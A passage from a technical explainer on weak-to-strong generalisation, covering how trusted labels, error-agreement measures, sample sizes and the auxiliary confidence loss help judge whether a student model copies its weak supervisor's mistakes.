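More unlabelled data cannot show whether the limit helped, as Li and Cai prove with a small example. Each input contains three independent coin flips, *u*, *z* and *v*, each +1 or −1. The supervisor answers 2*u* + *z* + *v*. The student cannot represent *v*, so it learns 2*u* + *z*. The correct answer is either ½*u* + *v* or its negative, −½*u* − *v*. In the first case, the student's mean squared error is 4.25 and the supervisor's is 3.25, so the limit did harm. In the second, the errors are 8.25 and 11.25, so it helped.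 The inputs and the supervisor's and student's answers are identical in the two cases, so only labels from another source can distinguish them.

Choosing by weak labels can substantially reduce performance. In Burns and colleagues' experiments on language tasks, stopping training when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest gave a PGR about 10 percentage points lower than stopping when true accuracy was highest, which can be measured only with correct labels.

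Error agreement is more informative when there is a ceiling model as well as trusted labels. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained 12 pairs of open language models on 15 of the tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. They then sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model had answered them correctly. Where the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the student was right on 71.9% of questions and therefore repeated the supervisor's error on about 28%. The student probably copied these errors from the supervisor, because the ceiling model could answer the same questions.

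The same sorting exposed a problem with PGR, which treats the ceiling model's accuracy as the most the student could reach. Where the ceiling model was wrong and the supervisor was right, the student was right on 42.2% of questions, so it had learned some things from its supervisor that the ceiling model missed. On average, the supervisor scored 79.2%, the student 82.5% and the ceiling model 86.3%, for a PGR of about 0.46. Goel and colleagues estimate that a student combining the knowledge of the supervisor and the ceiling model could reach 89.2%. Using that figure as the ceiling would lower the PGR to 0.33.

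They also use a measure of shared mistakes that corrects for chance. Two accurate models agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated, so raw agreement exaggerates how much one copies the other. For yes-or-no questions, with every answer counted as certain, the corrected measure is

(agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the share of questions on which two unrelated models with the same accuracies would both be right or both be wrong. For student A and its supervisor, it is 0.70 × 0.73 + 0.30 × 0.27, or 0.592. The corrected measure, which is 0 when agreement is no higher than chance, is 0.78 for student A and 0.42 for student B.

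### How many trusted labels are enough

If each student is tested on its own random sample of 200 trusted questions, the difference between A and B has a standard error of 4.2 points, so a gap of 7 points is only about 1.7 standard errors. With 500 questions each, the same gap is about 2.6 standard errors. By a common rule of thumb, the gap should be at least two standard errors, which takes about 290 questions per student here.

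Testing both students on the same questions is more efficient than using separate samples, which can differ in how many hard questions they contain. With a shared sample, only the questions that one student gets right and the other gets wrong affect the comparison. McNemar's test is the usual way to check whether these questions favour one student more often than coin flips would.

The gain from pairing depends on how much the students' mistakes overlap. If their mistakes are unrelated after accounting for whether the supervisor was right, B alone is right on about 15.5 questions per 100 and A alone on about 8.5. With 200 shared questions, the 7-point gap is then 2.0 standard errors. If the mistakes overlap as much as they can, those counts fall to 10 and 3, and the gap is 2.8 standard errors. Two limited versions of one pretrained model probably share many mistakes, so a paired test suits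 them especially well.

Someone who can choose which questions to label can do better still. Both students can easily answer a large unlabelled pool, and only the questions where they disagree then need trusted labels. In the case with unrelated mistakes, finding 200 disagreements takes about 830 questions, and B is right on roughly 65% of the disagreements, a gap of about four standard errors. These labels don't directly measure overall accuracy or error agreement, so a smaller random sample is still necessary.

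Comparing more settings may also require more labels. Li and Cai simulated deciding whether a student would improve on each of many weak supervisors. When all the decisions depended on the same unknown quantity, about 100 to 110 trusted labels were enough to get every decision right 90% of the time, whether there were 2 decisions or 256. When the decisions were unrelated, the number of labels rose from 175 for 2 decisions to 749 for 256. By the same logic, comparing ten nearly identical ranks takes few extra labels, though comparing ten very different students may take more.

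The trusted labels have errors too. If a random 5% are wrong, the measured gap between A and B shrinks from 7 points to 6.3. Errors shared with the supervisor are more harmful. If the people who supply the trusted labels have the same blind spot as the supervisor, the student that copies it will score higher, and collecting more labels from them will not reveal the mistake.

### Training on the trusted labels instead

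A few hundred reliable labels could also be used to train the student directly, which would avoid the supervisor's errors altogether. This is the better use of the labels if there are enough of them, but it is unclear how many that takes.

Li and Cai answer it for linear students with normally distributed inputs. Training directly on trusted labels has to learn every direction in the features that matters for the task. Choosing among students that have already learned from weak labels only has to settle a few comparisons, but it cannot remove the error that even the best of these students has. Roughly, direct training overtakes choosing when the number of trusted labels exceeds

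noise variance × (directions to learn − comparisons to settle) / error left in the best weakly trained student

The remaining error excludes any part of the truth that the student's features cannot express. With a noise variance of 1, 200 directions, 4 comparisons and a remaining error of 0.2, the crossover is at about 980 labels. If the best weakly trained student has a remaining error of only 0.05, the crossover is at about 3,900 labels. The formula does not cover methods that mix the two approaches, such as using trusted labels to correct the chosen student's remaining errors.

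The two uses of trusted labels can be compared in one experiment. Half of the labels can train an additional student, such as a linear head on the frozen features or on the features of a student already trained on the weak labels. The other half can then test it against the limited students. If the additional student performs better, the trusted labels were more useful as training data.

Training on all the reliable labels leaves none for testing whether the result is any good. EleutherAI makes a similar point about people supervising models more capable than themselves. Even if a student generalises as its supervisors intend, someone has to verify this with a source more reliable than the supervision itself.

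### Changing the objective

Capacity limits leave the target of training alone and restrict how the student can reach it. The auxiliary confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues introduced to weak-to-strong training, changes the target:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂_t(x))

CE is the cross-entropy, f(x) is the student's probability of "yes" for input *x*, and f_w(x) is the supervisor's. f̂_t(x) is the student's answer turned into a definite label, 1 if f(x) is above a threshold *t* and 0 otherwise. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts.

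The formula is the same as ordinary cross-entropy with a mixed target, (1 − α) · f_w(x) + α · f̂_t(x). Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, the student gives it 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5. Ordinary training pulls the student towards 0.8. With α = 0.75, the student's 0.3 is rounded down to 0 and the target is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2, so training makes the student more confident in its disagreement.

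The same mechanism can reinforce a copied error. If the student has already moved to 0.6, the target becomes 0.95, which is further towards "yes" than the supervisor. The method therefore works best when the student leans towards the right answer before it learns the supervisor's mistakes. If the student learns an error almost immediately, such as one it can read directly from the prompt, it has little time to lean towards the right answer first.

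Burns and colleagues raised α gradually from 0 over the first fifth of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. They set the threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes". This relies on knowing that half of the correct answers are "yes". For tasks with a different share, they suggest computing it from the supervisor's predictions. They consider this balancing practical only for classification with few possible answers.

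With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students also repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors. In a few of the most successful cases, a student matched the correct labels more often than it matched the supervisor's labels it was trained on. For smaller students, the loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. The researchers checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, but they held out the largest model and about half of the language tasks.

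EleutherAI found much less benefit with its Qwen supervisor and Llama student, which are closer in size. The confidence loss did better than ordinary cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but a paired t-test gave a p-value of 0.135, which is weak evidence of an average improvement. If each dataset were a coin flip, 16 or more wins would happen only about 1.3% of the time. But the t-test also takes the size of each difference into account, so on some of the five datasets where the confidence loss did worse, the gap was probably large compared with its typical gain. EleutherAI notes that Burns and colleagues' results also show little effect for models this close in size.

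The organisation also tried two variants, one that used the student's probabilities instead of its definite answers and one that trained only on examples the student was still unsure about. Neither was convincingly better than cross-entropy.

### Comparing limits with changed objectives

Burns and colleagues found more support for changing the objective than for limiting capacity, although their tests of limits were only preliminary. EleutherAI's experiments don't allow a clean comparison of the two approaches, because every student trained with a changed objective also had a rank-8 adapter.

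Comparisons from 2025 are mostly between one changed objective and another. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) includes plain fine-tuning, the confidence loss and four other losses among its baselines. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) tests confidence losses and bootstrapping on images and text. Xu and colleagues' experiments compare the confidence loss with a loss that mixes standard and reversed cross-entropy based on the supervisor's confidence.

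The search by Wen and colleagues covers more kinds of methods. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, none of them a capacity limit, and reached a PGR of at most 0.23 on chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 after a total of 800 hours.

Most of the agents' methods that the researchers describe change the weak labels or choose among them. One method reached a PGR of 0.75 by keeping the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the structure of the frozen student's features, among other criteria. This resembles EleutherAI's failed attempt to remove the labels that a probe disagreed with, although EleutherAI removed only about a tenth of the data. Another method, which reached 0.93, trains a low-rank adapter and rewards it for judging two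 replies consistently when their order is swapped. Limits and changed objectives can therefore work together, but this result does not show how much the adapter contributed.

A high PGR in one experiment may not carry over to another. One of the agents' best methods, which estimates when the supervisor is likely to be wrong and corrects its labels, reached a PGR of 0.78 in the small experiment. When Wen and colleagues applied it to a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, it improved the score by half a point, which is within the noise. They suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge, since they tried only one simple way of asking it which reply was better.

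None of these studies compares limits and changed objectives fairly, which would require giving both the same models, amount of tuning and trusted labels. Anyone running the procedure above can add the confidence loss as another candidate, with and without a limit.

### Reading the results

Knowing a head's ceiling helps to explain a disappointing result. In *AdapterTune* (2026), which used correct labels, adapters beat a linear head in all 15 combinations of image dataset and pretrained model, by 14.7 points on average. The gain ranged from 0.6 points on photographs of pets to 50.8 on photographs of house numbers. If a head trained on weak labels does badly on house numbers, its low ceiling may explain much more of the result than the supervisor's errors do.

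The adapters also beat full fine-tuning in 10 of the 15 combinations. But all the methods shared one set of training settings, so tuning each one separately might change that result.

Biases outside the task need a separate test because the trusted labels do not cover them. Feng and colleagues recommend asking the student directly about a suspected preference and counting how often it appears in answers to everyday requests, such as writing a short story. Many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but mentioned the teacher's favourite animal elsewhere.

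| Symptom | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| High error agreement, high ceiling | The limit leaves the supervisor's error within the student's reach, perhaps because it is a simple pattern or already in the features. | Try a different kind of limit or the confidence loss before tightening this one. Look for the pattern and correct those labels if possible. |
| Low error agreement, low ceiling | The limit keeps out the truth as well as the errors. | Loosen the limit. Replace a linear head with an adapter, or try a different layer. |
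| No change across ranks | Even rank 1 is enough to learn the error, or the student copies little at any rank. A poorly chosen learning rate can also hide a difference. | Retune the learning rate at each rank. If error agreement stays high, treat it as in the first row. If it is close to the ceiling model's own, there may be little copying to prevent. |
| A bias appears outside the task | The supervisor's labels or text contain a hidden preference that is a simple change for the student, especially if both share a base model. | Repeat the test with a looser limit and with a supervisor from another model family. Do not rely on more data from the same supervisor to remove the bias. |
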